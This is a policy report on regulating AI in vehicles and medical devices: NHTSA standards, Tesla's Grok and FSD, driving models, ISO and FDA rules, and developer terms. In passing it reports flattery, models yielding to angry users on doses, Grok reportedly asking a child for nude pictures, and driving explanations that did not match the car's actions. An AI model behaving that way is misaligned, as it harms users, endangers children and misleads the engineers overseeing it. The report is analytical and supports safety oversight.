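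During the first Trump administration, NHTSA worried that an objective standard for automated driving might be impossible because road situations vary without limit. Morrison now thinks the technology, and experts' understanding of it, have advanced enough to try. In a Bloomberg interview carried by Claims Journal, Morrison said officials want to finish before Trump's term ends in January 2029. That is less than three years after the March announcement, while Morrison estimates that a new or changed safety standard takes seven years on average.

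The agency is still developing its test methods. NHTSA (2026) told Congress in March that it was studying simulation, independent trip recorders, and track tests that mix real and virtual objects. It was also finishing "introductory research" into the AI techniques used in driving systems and how to validate them.

Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, which is difficult if the software does not behave the same way every time. Suppose a standard required 300 runs past a stopped school bus without a violation. A system that averages one violation in 300 runs would still pass about 37 percent of the time, while one that averages one in 3,000 would fail about 10 percent of the time. The test would be objective, since anyone could count the violations, but a manufacturer could be certain of passing only if its system almost never committed one.

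NHTSA would also have to decide how the standard applies to updates. If a manufacturer proved these abilities only when it certified a new car, an update could weaken them a month later. In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving, but the regulation will not bind American companies unless NHTSA writes it into a federal rule.

NHTSA has moved faster to remove equipment rules written for human drivers. Between March and June 2026 it proposed changes to standards on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters, tyre labels and brakes. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October the agency proposed further equipment rules, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only an ADS can drive. These proposals would make it easier to sell cars without manual controls, but they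 include no test of how the cars drive. In June the agency also withdrew AV STEP, an oversight programme that the Biden administration had proposed. Companies had indicated that few would join, and safety groups objected that it was voluntary.

### Safety-case bills in Congress

Congress could change this system by passing the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would require a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Covington, the bill would also direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specifically for automated vehicles and would let developers remove manual controls. A safety case can cover things that no single track test measures, such as how a company trains its remote assistants. It would also suit changing software if the company had to revise it before each important update. However, someone would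 have to check the argument, and NHTSA is only beginning to study how to validate the AI involved.

The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give NHTSA one year to decide on an exemption request. A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set federal safety requirements for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks, under a different agency. A House committee approved that bill in late May 2026. By the middle of the year, committees had held hearings on numerous vehicle safety bills. Any that do not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

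### The dispute over Tesla's statistics

Oversight that relies on evidence from the road depends on that evidence being sound. Tesla has claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the driver must still supervise, is up to ten times safer than one driven by a human. In a letter of 16 June 2026, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims. Much of their criticism came from a Reuters investigation published in May.

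According to the letter, Tesla counted crashes of its own cars in which an airbag went off, then compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. The national figures include many milder crashes, so the comparison makes Tesla look safer than it is. The company also compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features, and this also favours Tesla.

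Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. A short window has some justification, because a driver who took control 20 seconds before a crash may have caused it. But it could also exclude a crash in which the driver took control six seconds before impact to escape a dangerous manoeuvre. Tesla also collects its data automatically over a wireless connection, which a severe crash can destroy. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor reception can affect what it records.

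This means Tesla's figures cannot support a claim as precise as "ten times safer", though it does not show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver. NHTSA cannot supply a better figure from its crash reports because companies do not have to include mileage. The senators add that Tesla regularly withholds details of its crashes as confidential business information.

The senators asked NHTSA to require data on mileage, fleet size and incidents without a crash, and to answer their questions by 6 July. The agency had already described the order in May as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. That is a fair account of the order's purpose, but it means no federal body routinely checks the safety statistics that companies use in their advertising.

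### Acting afterwards or reviewing first

A strong argument for NHTSA's approach is that it allows fast corrections. Waymo began sending out its correction six days after deciding to and finished within another two weeks. If it had needed approval first, its cars might have kept passing school buses while officials reviewed the application. As with medical devices, real use also produces far more evidence than testing. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 15 million miles between mid-September and the start of the correction, and the 12 citations involved a situation that testing before release had evidently missed.

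Review before sale could also become a bottleneck, as the wait for the Zoox decision suggests. Nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. The Congressional Research Service cites industry studies of about 7 million miles of driverless operation that found 85 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than with human drivers. If those results hold more widely, delaying the technology would lead to more deaths. However, the studies covered only limited areas, and an average across all driving can hide a serious fault in one rare situation.

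One argument for earlier review is that children at a bus stop did not agree to take part in a test of new software. Another is that acting afterwards works poorly for faults that are hard to see, as with the insulin adviser. The school bus violations were easy to notice because Austin's buses carried cameras and passing a stopped bus is plainly illegal, but a car that leaves slightly too little room for cyclists might draw no complaints. Even a fault that people notice can return, as the repeated recalls over closed freeway lanes show.

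Requiring NHTSA to approve every software release would probably do more harm than good, because it would delay urgent repairs as well as new faults. A better rule would require companies to run a standard set of tests before each release and send NHTSA the results without waiting for a reply. The tests could cover school buses, construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the agency could add situations when its investigations revealed new weaknesses. Companies might tune their software to the known tests, so NHTSA would need to vary the details. Waymo validated its November correction before sending it out, so reporting the results would hardly have delayed it. If the rule had applied in August, the tests might have exposed the fault, as long as they included a car that had already stopped for a school bus and had to stay stopped.

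## General-purpose models in cars: assistants and driving systems

General-purpose models are now used in cars in two ways. As assistants, they talk with the people in the cabin and operate some of the car's functions. As the starting point for driving systems, they help turn camera images into a path for the car to follow. Standard tests of how a car handles school buses and construction zones would examine its driving, but not what its voice assistant tells the driver. The two uses fail in different ways and fall under different rules, but Tesla has begun to connect them.

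### From microphone to vehicle function

Software in the car waits for a wake phrase or a button press, then sends the speech, or a transcript of it, to a model that usually runs on remote servers. If the driver only wants an answer, the model writes one and the car reads it aloud. If the request concerns a vehicle function, the model calls a tool that the carmaker has defined, and software in the car checks the call before carrying it out. The model can operate only what is on the carmaker's list of tools, so the list is the carmaker's strongest protection against a misunderstood request.

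Tesla's assistant is Grok, a chatbot from xAI, an AI company in which Tesla has invested. Grok was in use across Tesla's fleet by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It began with no tools, and Tessie's *Version 2025.26* (2025), a copy of Tesla's July 2025 release notes, states that Grok "does not issue commands to your car". On 8 December 2025, Tesla began releasing an update that let Grok add and change navigation destinations, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *2025.44.25.1 Release Notes* (2025). Tessie's *Version 2026.20.6.3* still rules out all other car controls. In the summer of 2026, Tesla added commands for phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox, according to Electrek. The 1 September release notes, in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.200* (2026), list no command for steering, speed or braking.

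Volkswagen, which announced in 2024 that it would add ChatGPT to some of its cars, gave the chatbot less access to the car. Volkswagen's own assistant handles the requests it can and forwards only the rest to ChatGPT, which the company says has no access to vehicle data. This makes a wrong command unlikely, but it also means ChatGPT answers questions about the car without data on its current state.

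Which company receives a driver's conversations with the car affects who can find faults in them. Tesla's *Voice Commands* says that, under the older system, Tesla captures transcripts of many spoken commands to improve quality. With Grok, xAI processes the conversations, and Tesla's *Grok* says they remain anonymous to Tesla and unlinked to the vehicle. This protects the driver's privacy, but it also means that Tesla, which is responsible for any recall, may be unable to match a bad answer to what the car or driver did next.

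### What conversation does to a driver's attention

NHTSA's voluntary distraction guidelines cover built-in screens and controls. They recommend that glances away from the road average no more than two seconds and that drivers look away for no more than 12 seconds in total during a task. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* that the agency planned a later set for voice systems but has never published it.

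Monk and colleagues, who work for Google and the consultancy Exponent, tested Google's Gemini Live assistant with 32 drivers on public roads in Maryland. A device on the driver's collarbone vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver had to respond by pressing a switch worn on one finger. Drivers miss more of these signals when a task takes more mental effort. For comparison, the drivers also followed directions on the screen, made hands-free phone calls, and did a hard memory test in which they checked sums while remembering words.

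| Task | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions only | 28.7 percent | 0.58 seconds | 16.5 seconds |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1 percent | 0.60 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| Gemini, single question | 44.5 percent | 0.70 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| Gemini, longer conversation | 43.0 percent | 0.63 seconds | 10.1 seconds |
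| Memory test | 52.3 percent | 0.48 seconds | 13.3 seconds |

The total times are hard to compare because the tasks lasted from about 35 seconds for a single question to five or six minutes for the directions and the memory test. Only the single question met NHTSA's criterion, which requires at least 85 percent of drivers to stay below 12 seconds. Because tasks differ so much in length, that limit suits a short task, such as choosing a radio station, better than an open-ended conversation.

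Drivers who talked to Gemini missed about 50% more signals than those who only followed directions, and about as many as those on the phone. Monk and colleagues consider this acceptable because large studies of everyday driving have found no increase in crashes during hands-free calls. That may be because drivers slow down or stop talking when traffic gets difficult. Monk and colleagues also found no sign that the load on drivers grew during longer conversations, at least up to 14 exchanges or six minutes.

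The researchers acknowledge that the signal test distinguishes poorly between tasks of moderate difficulty, so a similar score does not establish that using the assistant is as demanding as a phone call. All the participants already used a voice assistant at least three times a week, none was over 60, and the route avoided highways.

Older work by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring association, suggests that these choices matter. Streetsblog California (2015) reports that in a study of 257 drivers, voice tasks distracted older people more, and practice did not reduce the distraction. According to Automotive Fleet, the distraction could last for 27 seconds after a task ended, in which time a car at 45 miles an hour would travel about 540 metres. But those systems required rigid commands, and drivers may find a modern assistant easier to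 talk to.

In *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), forty people drove a simulator with no assistant, with one that played scripted lines, and with one based on ChatGPT. Their acceleration and lane position varied least with ChatGPT. This is encouraging for long, dull journeys, when talking may keep a driver alert. But earlier research has found that mental load can also make lane-keeping steadier while slowing a driver's reaction to a hazard, so steadier driving doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention.

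This evidence shows that talking to an assistant measurably reduces a driver's attention, but not that it causes crashes. NHTSA has no guideline, even a voluntary one, that states how much of this distraction is acceptable.

### Wrong answers and unsuitable content

Carmakers publish little about how often their assistants give wrong answers about the car, but one likely cause of such errors is outdated documentation. In April 2026, four months after Tesla began giving Grok control of navigation, the company still stated on its support page that Grok does not issue commands to the vehicle. An assistant that retrieved its answer from that page would have been wrong about its own abilities. Frequent updates make such errors likely, because someone has to revise the documents every time the car changes.

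An in-car assistant's wrong answer about whether Tesla's FSD needs supervision could be fatal, while one about the glovebox is harmless. NHTSA could act on either error only by treating it as a safety defect, which would be easier with a pattern of wrong answers than with a single one.

The evidence about children is mainly individual reports. CBC News reported in October 2025 that a mother in Toronto said Grok had asked her 12-year-old son for nude pictures during a conversation about football in the family's Tesla. One family's account cannot show how common such replies are. A child in the back seat can hear and talk to an assistant that an adult has set up, and Tesla owners can choose Grok personalities ranging from "Storyteller" to "Unhinged".

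NHTSA has little authority here, because the Safety Act deals with accidents and the injuries they cause. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is a closer fit. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from telling minors to engage in sexually explicit conduct. However, that duty applies to users the operator knows are minors, and Grok in a Tesla can be used without an account. The law also exempts some simple voice assistants, so whether it applies in a car may depend on which personality is switched on.

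### From camera images to a planned path

Older driving systems divide the work among separate programs. One finds the other road users, another predicts their movements, and a third plans a route around them. A vision-language-action model does most of this in a single network that grew out of a model trained on images and text from the internet. The process usually runs as follows:

1. An encoder cuts each camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, in the same format the model uses for pieces of words.
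2. The model processes these together with the car's recent motion and, in some designs, a written instruction such as "turn left at the junction".
3. Some models then generate a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because a cyclist is moving into the lane.
4. The model produces a path, which is a series of positions for the next few seconds.
5. Conventional software converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

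Designs differ most in the fourth step. EMMA, a research model that Waymo described in 2024, is built on Google's Gemini and writes the path as text, one pair of coordinates after another. Nvidia's Alpamayo models pass the result to a second network, which starts with a random path and refines it repeatedly until a car could physically follow it. Alpamayo 1, which Nvidia released openly in January 2026, plans 6.4 seconds ahead in 64 steps.

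Starting with a general-purpose model can help because driving data contain few examples of rare events. The internet data used to train such a model probably include pictures and descriptions of a mattress on a motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, even if no test car has encountered either. But a driving model can be several steps removed from the original general-purpose model. Alpamayo builds on Cosmos-Reason, which Nvidia trained to reason about physical scenes. Nvidia made an early version of Cosmos-Reason from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A carmaker that adapts a model like Alpamayo inherits behaviour from training that another company did for other purposes.

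Tesla publishes less about its design. In 2024 it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in FSD's city driving with a single network, according to Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024). Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, reports that Tesla trained the image-processing software in the November 2026 version on millions of internet videos and uses the same software in its robotaxis and its humanoid robot, Optimus. Part of FSD is therefore no longer specific to cars, though that does not mean FSD was developed from a chatbot.

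### What published driving tests measure

The cheapest test is open-loop, in which the model plans a path for a recorded drive and researchers compare it with the path the human driver took. A common score is the average displacement error,

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

where p̂ₜ is the planned position at step t, pₜ is the human's position, and T is the number of steps. A lower score means closer imitation, which is only loosely related to safety. If the human overtook a cyclist and the model would have waited behind, the model scores badly for a safe decision. If it follows the human's path to within 30 centimetres but clips the cyclist, it scores well. Researchers also often let the model propose several paths and count only the closest, whereas a real car has to choose one.

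In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Zhiqi Li and colleagues exposed a further weakness. On a widely used set of recorded drives, a simple planner that received the car's own speed and motion, but no camera images, scored about as well as leading systems that used cameras. Most of the drives were so uneventful that a planner could do well by predicting that the car would continue as before.

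In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so its mistakes affect what happens next. Nvidia used both kinds of test for Alpamayo-R1, the research version it described in 2025. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that produced a path without an explanation, and in simulation it had fewer close encounters with other road users. In a real car, it produced each plan in 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels less than three metres.

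These results support Nvidia's claim that reasoning in words helps with planning. They are little evidence of whether the car is safe enough, because they compare one Nvidia model with another, not with a human driver. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule used earlier for test conversations, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its system has a lower death rate. Nvidia itself describes Alpamayo 1 as a research model that lacks the necessary backup safety mechanisms and has not had automotive-grade validation.

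The written explanations could help a safety engineer find out why a car braked, but only if they reflect what determined the car's path. Nvidia found that extra training improved the agreement between Alpamayo-R1's explanations and its actions by 37 percent, so the two did not always agree before. Even full agreement would not prove that the stated reason determined the action.

Tesla's own figures are even harder to interpret. The company claims that the November version of FSD is 25 times better at avoiding critical driver interventions. Nedelea points out that Tesla does not give the previous version's miles between interventions, or the conditions in which they were measured.

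### What the industry standards ask of a learned component

Car engineers rely on several standards to argue that a system is safe, though NHTSA requires none of them. The standards differ mainly in the kind of failure they address.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings set a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. The engineers then write safety requirements, trace them to individual pieces of software, and check that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. This works poorly for a neural network. Its code mostly repeats the same multiplications, so a test with a single image may run nearly every line. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, and no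 engineer can trace the requirement "yield to pedestrians" to a particular group of them.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that occur when nothing is broken. A typical case is a camera system that works as designed but misses a child in a raincoat at dusk. Under the standard, engineers search for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet. This approach suits learned systems much better. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the car too much. An assistant that agrees the car can manage the motorway alone encourages this misuse, so a careful analysis of the driving system ought to include the assistant.

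ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both approaches to AI. Under it, the maker defines the inputs a component must handle, derives safety requirements for the component, sets matching requirements for the training and test data, and assembles the evidence into a safety argument. The maker of a network that only detects pedestrians can do all this, for example by requiring detection at 80 metres in rain and then checking that the data contain enough wet streets.

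The same steps soon require a specification that a general-purpose model lacks. Alibaba did not train Qwen2.5-VL to meet a driving requirement and has not published the full training data. Nvidia or a carmaker can specify the driving data added later, but not what the model learned before that. A test may show that the model handles ambulances correctly, but not whether it learned to do so from thousands of real examples or from a film.

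UL 4600, first published in 2020, avoids part of this problem because it prescribes neither a design nor a pass mark. The maker writes a safety case, an independent assessor examines it, and the maker tracks on-road measurements that would show if the safety case was wrong. A maker can argue for a component with no complete specification if the evidence is good enough. But the standard was designed for vehicles that drive without human supervision, not for FSD as Tesla sells it to private owners.

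In response to the complaint about specifications, defenders of general-purpose models reasonably argue that nobody can specify everything a human driver has learned either, and that the specification needs to cover the finished car's driving. ISO 26262 also lets engineers assign the full safety requirement to one component and treat another as untrusted, provided the two are sufficiently independent. A conventional program could check every path the model proposes and brake if following it would cause a collision. Nvidia offers carmakers an arrangement of this kind, with a conventional driving system running beside the learned one.

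Such a check works well for collisions, which are easy to define. It is less useful for a rule like stopping for a school bus, because the conventional program must recognise the bus, its lights and its stop arm. If the program uses the same image-processing network as the model, both may miss the bus. A monitor can therefore fill in some of the missing specification, but mostly for hazards engineers could already specify.

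### When a spoken request changes how the car drives

In June 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that owners would be able to direct FSD by talking to Grok. TechDefused's *Elon Musk is adding a voice interface to Full Self-Driving* gives two of his examples: "turn right here" and "drop at the entrance first, then park far away". Musk expected the feature in about three months. Neither the September release notes nor Nedelea's account of the November version mentions it.

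Assistants and driving systems are already connected to a limited extent. Grok can change the navigation destination, and FSD follows the navigation route, so a driver who asks Grok for the nearest charging station while FSD is on can change where the car turns. But Grok can affect FSD only through the navigation system, which sends FSD just a route along mapped roads. If Grok picks the wrong charging station, the car should still drive there safely.

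A spoken command such as "Turn right here" removes some of that protection. Drivers can already influence which way FSD turns by switching on the indicator early, according to *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. An indicator gives the car one of two directions, and engineers can test both at every kind of junction. A spoken command can refer to a driveway, a bus lane or a one-way street, and the meaning of "here" changes as the car moves. At 45 miles an hour, the car travels 40 metres if a remote server takes two seconds to interpret the words.

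The British company Wayve faced this problem in 2024 with LINGO-2, a driving model that accepts instructions in ordinary language. LINGO-2 drove on public roads, but Wayve tested the instructions in a simulator and said more work was needed before language could control a real car reliably and safely.

Testing the assistant and the driving system separately would not be enough. Suppose Grok interprets 99.9 percent of driving instructions correctly, and FSD safely carries out 99.9 percent of those. If the failures are independent, about one instruction in 500 goes wrong. But a confusing junction makes an instruction harder both to interpret and to carry out, so the failures are probably not independent, and only testing the two systems together would reveal the real rate. FSD had 1.1 million subscriptions in 2025, according to Fortune. If each subscriber gave one instruction a day, even one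 failure in 10,000 would mean 110 failures a day.

A driver who talks to an assistant while supervising FSD still has to notice a mistake and take over within seconds. None of the distraction studies described above tested this. TechDefused argues that a car that responds like a chauffeur will seem more capable than it is. It offers no measurements, but Bond and colleagues found that drivers rated the ChatGPT-based assistant as more competent than the scripted one and trusted it more. Some of that trust may carry over to the driving system if the same voice appears to do the driving.

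In a well-designed system, FSD could refuse an unsafe instruction, and Grok would report the refusal honestly and not give in when the driver insisted. FSD's refusal is a driving function that Tesla can specify and test, while Grok's response to the driver is an alignment property that comes largely from xAI's training and could change with the next version of Grok. xAI can test whether Grok correctly interprets "turn right here", and Tesla's driving engineers can test whether the car turns right safely, but only Tesla can test both in a moving car with a driver who argues. Tesla's release notes describe what Grok can do but give no test results, and Tesla does not have to show any to NHTSA before the feature reaches customers.

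## What product makers can learn from and demand of model developers

Tesla has invested in xAI, so it may be able to find out why a new version of Grok behaves differently from the last. The company behind the insulin adviser is one of many customers of its model developer, and mostly gets the developer's public documents. American device law still makes that company responsible for showing that the whole product works, including the part it bought.

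### What the product maker cannot see

This rule makes sense because only the product maker knows who its users are, what instructions it has given the model and what happens if a reply is wrong. For example, a developer could not learn from testing its model that a dosing table in someone else's app depends on the model extracting a glucose reading correctly.

But the maker has to plan its tests with little information about the model. Developers rarely publish their training data, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because of copyright lawsuits. Without the data, the insulin company cannot check whether it includes the questions in a medical benchmark, or whether its information about insulin comes mainly from outdated guidelines. Developers publish only some of their test results, often as averages over many subjects, and their update notes seldom list what got worse. MedTech Dive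 points out that the FDA may not know how the underlying model works either.

The reasons behind an update can matter as much as the test scores. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI later disclosed that its formal tests had looked good, but that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. A device maker told of those doubts would have known what to test first.

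Even model developers lack some of the information that product makers need. A developer usually cannot trace a behaviour, such as giving in to an angry user, to particular training examples, so the product maker would still need to do a lot of testing even if the developer disclosed everything it knew.

### Model cards and system cards

The most useful public document is often the model card. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 as a short record of what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people, and where not to use it. Developers of the most capable models often publish a longer system card, which also describes the safeguards around the model.

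OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 reports a flattery score, where lower is better, of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. The insulin company could treat that drop as a reason to prefer the newer model, but it could not work out from the scores how often the model gives in when a patient disputes a dose, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for its own purposes. A model can also improve on average while getting worse in one kind of conversation.

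Some developers disclose far more than others. The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI, whose chatbot was already in Tesla's cars, scored 14.

### Medical rules for bought-in software

Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rule has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that includes rules on how device makers control their suppliers. Makers must choose suppliers by criteria that reflect the device's risk, check what they deliver and keep records. Where applicable, makers must also get suppliers to agree in writing to announce changes in advance.

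That agreement covers only changes that affect whether the component meets the maker's purchasing requirements. If the insulin company's requirements specify response times but not how the model should handle a patient who argues, the developer could make the model more agreeable without having to announce it. A developer also doesn't break any FDA rule by refusing to sign, in which case the maker must buy elsewhere or justify going without the agreement.

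The FDA issued its guidance on off-the-shelf software in 1999, with products such as operating systems in mind, and last revised it in 2023. The agency asks the device maker to identify the exact version of the software, describe what it does in the device, show that it works, and explain how changes will be tracked. For the riskiest devices, the maker should also establish that the software's developer used sound methods, preferably by auditing the developer. If an audit is impossible and a serious hazard remains, the FDA warns that the software may not be appropriate for the device.

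Read strictly, that advice could rule out a general-purpose model in the insulin adviser, since few developers would let a small app company audit their training. The company's best response is to limit what the model can do, as UpDoc did by leaving the dose to fixed software. According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, the FDA recommends that makers consider a more basic question, whether generative AI is appropriate for the intended use at all.

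IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, defines "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) as generally available software that was not developed for use in a medical device, or older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose model therefore counts as SOUP even if the company that trained it is known.

The standard permits SOUP under conditions. If a software failure could injure someone, the maker must write down what the component has to do and what it needs to run. The maker must also record the component's name, manufacturer and version, check the developer's published list of known faults for anything hazardous, and plan for updates and obsolescence.

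Most of this works for a language model, except the list of faults. A database company can report that version 8.2 loses a record under certain conditions, and engineers can avoid those conditions. A model's tendency to agree with angry patients has no such clear trigger. It shows up in some conversations but not others and varies with the wording. The product maker has to draw up its own list by testing, and other companies that use the same model have to repeat the work.

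### The safety element out of context

Carmakers have long bought parts from suppliers that did not know which car the part would go into. ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctioning electronics and software, lets suppliers develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a use for the part, derives safety requirements from its assumptions and develops the part to meet those requirements. It lists its assumptions in a manual, and the carmaker must check each one against the actual vehicle.

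For example, a supplier might develop a steering sensor on the assumption that the car will detect a lost signal within 20 milliseconds and switch to a backup. If the carmaker's software takes 50 milliseconds, the supplier's safety analysis no longer holds, and either the supplier has to change the sensor or the carmaker has to change the car.

The developer of a voice assistant's model could state its assumptions in the same way. It might warn that the model sometimes misinterprets requests, that the car must therefore block unsafe commands itself, and that the carmaker should not rely on the model's memory for facts about driver assistance. Written assumptions also help a carmaker notice when its own changes have made them false. If xAI had stated in writing that it assumed Grok controlled nothing in the car, Tesla would have broken that assumption in December 2025 by letting Grok set navigation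 destinations, even if the model itself had not changed.

A general-purpose model does not qualify as a safety element out of context just because its developer lists its assumptions. The supplier of such an element must follow the standard in developing it, from the assumed requirements onward, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model starts with broad training and no particular vehicle requirement. Still, writing down assumptions would be worth copying in medicine. Under IEC 62304, the device maker records what it needs from a bought-in component, but the supplier does not have to state any assumptions.

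### The FDA's proposed master file

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA describes a possible way for model developers to inform the regulator without revealing their secrets to product makers. Suppliers can already submit a confidential device master file to the agency, and the FDA asks whether developers of general-purpose models should voluntarily do the same, in what it calls a Foundation Model Device Master File. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, cited by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), compares this to a maker of gel capsules that may not want to share its ingredients or methods with a drug company, although the FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug that uses the capsule.

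According to Hall Render, the file could describe:

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- the uses the developer supports, and known limitations and failures
- results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- safeguards
- commitments about updates, and whether the developer keeps logs that others can audit

A product maker could cite the file in its own application only with the developer's permission. FDA reviewers would then read the parts relevant to the device. If they found a gap, they would normally discuss the details with the developer, so the product maker might learn only that the file was inadequate.

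Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The FDA would still have to assess each device that cited the file. According to the law firm WSGR, reviewers could rely on one consistent body of information, and makers would not have to supply facts they may not have.

The idea probably needs no new law. Innolitics recalls that FDA staff suggested the existing master file programme in 2024, in the minutes of a meeting about a device built on a general-purpose model.

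A confidential file from the model developer to the FDA would help the reviewer much more than the product maker. If the developer told the FDA that its model often confuses units of glucose, the insulin company might not find out until it had built its app and applied for clearance. A shorter version for product makers, listing known failures and the conditions in which they occur, would do more to prevent bad designs. The developer would also need to add an entry to the file for every new version of the model, or reviewers would be reading about a version that the device no longer uses.

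### Why a developer might not file

The FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The developer would do the work and risk leaking its secrets, while most of the benefit would go to device makers, who are probably a small part of its business. A list of known failures could also become evidence against the developer if an injured patient sued.

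Innolitics suggests that a developer could use such disclosures to attract device makers as customers. This might work if several developers offered models of similar quality, since a device maker would have good reason to choose the developer whose file could speed up its application. It would work less well if one model were clearly better than the rest.

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and device companies all commented on the discussion paper. According to Vaidya, providers claimed that technology companies are best equipped to evaluate these devices. That is true of the finished device, but a product maker is often poorly equipped to evaluate the model inside it. A rule that only moved responsibility from doctors to "technology companies" would therefore leave it unclear which company had to do what. In December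 2025 the AHA, which represents American hospitals, asked the FDA for risk-based standards for post-deployment evaluation that would apply to both device vendors and developers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also represents model developers, prefers tests "under defined intended-use conditions". In practice, this leaves most of the testing to the product maker, because the developer does not define the device's use.

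Before the FDA published its paper, the Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, argued in a letter to the agency that training data are not the best measure of transparency. It said that the data are often proprietary and that knowing them does not guarantee that a model will work for the intended patients. The association wants the FDA to rely on documents that developers already release, which cover capabilities, known limitations, guidelines for use and examples of test results.

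The association is right that a maker usually learns more from test results than from a description of training data. But if developers only had to provide what they already publish, they would have no reason to explain what got worse in an update. The association also notes in its letter that when a hospital changes a device's prompts or adds its own documents, it is unclear whether the product maker needs a new clearance or the hospital has become a manufacturer. It asks the FDA to specify which duties fall on developers, which on deployers, and which on both.

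Device makers have mixed interests. They would gain from more disclosure, but their trade groups defended the existing quality rule in comments that RAPS reported. Under that rule, device makers get advance notice of a change only if the developer agrees to give it.

### What the developers' terms allow

A product maker must also check whether the developer's terms allow the model to be used in its product. The table shows terms that four developers published or had in force in 2025. Developers often revise these terms, and large customers can negotiate their own.

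| Developer and document | Medical use | Vehicle use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies of 29 October 2025 | No tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" | No automated high-stakes decisions on "product safety components" without human review |
| Google, Gemini API terms in 2025 | No use "in clinical practice" or in any way that "requires clearance or approval" from a device regulator | Google's general API terms exclude uses that "could lead to death, personal injury, or environmental damage" |
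| Anthropic, usage policy of 15 September 2025 | For medical guidance to consumers, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content" | The policy's list of high-risk uses does not include vehicles |
| Meta, acceptable use policy for Llama 4, April 2025 | No "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of a profession, including medicine | No "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" |

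Google's terms would have ruled out the insulin adviser, because a company that applied for clearance, as device law requires, would have broken its contract. Under Anthropic's policy, a professional would have had to check each piece of medical guidance before the patient saw it, which is hardly possible in a live conversation. OpenAI's wording is looser, and a doctor who sets the treatment plan in advance, as UpDoc's doctors do, might count as "appropriate involvement", but the product maker would want OpenAI to confirm that in writing.

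Meta's clause clearly excludes a driving system, though probably not a voice assistant that turns up the heating. Google's general terms would also bar an outside company from using the public service to drive a car. Waymo built its research model EMMA on Gemini, but Waymo and Google both belong to Alphabet.

These terms limit the developer's liability and give the product maker no information about how the model behaves. They also support the developer's position that its model has no medical purpose and is therefore not a medical device. Yet the same companies are seeking medical customers. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both launched products for healthcare organisations. These products come with arrangements for protecting patients' data, but those arrangements do not commit the developer to keeping the model's behaviour the same.

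### Keeping a version and losing it

The simplest protection against an unexpected change is version pinning. The developer gives each version a fixed name, often including a date, and the maker's software requests that version every time. If the software instead requests the "latest" version, the model changes whenever the developer points that label to a different version. In its 2025 documentation, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before such a change.

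Pinning a model version works only if the developer keeps serving that version under the same name. In May 2025 Google redirected requests for the dated March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the newer May version. Google had labelled the model a preview, and a device maker should not build on a preview, but the episode shows that a dated name alone does not guarantee a fixed model. A developer may also change the filters around a pinned model without changing the model.

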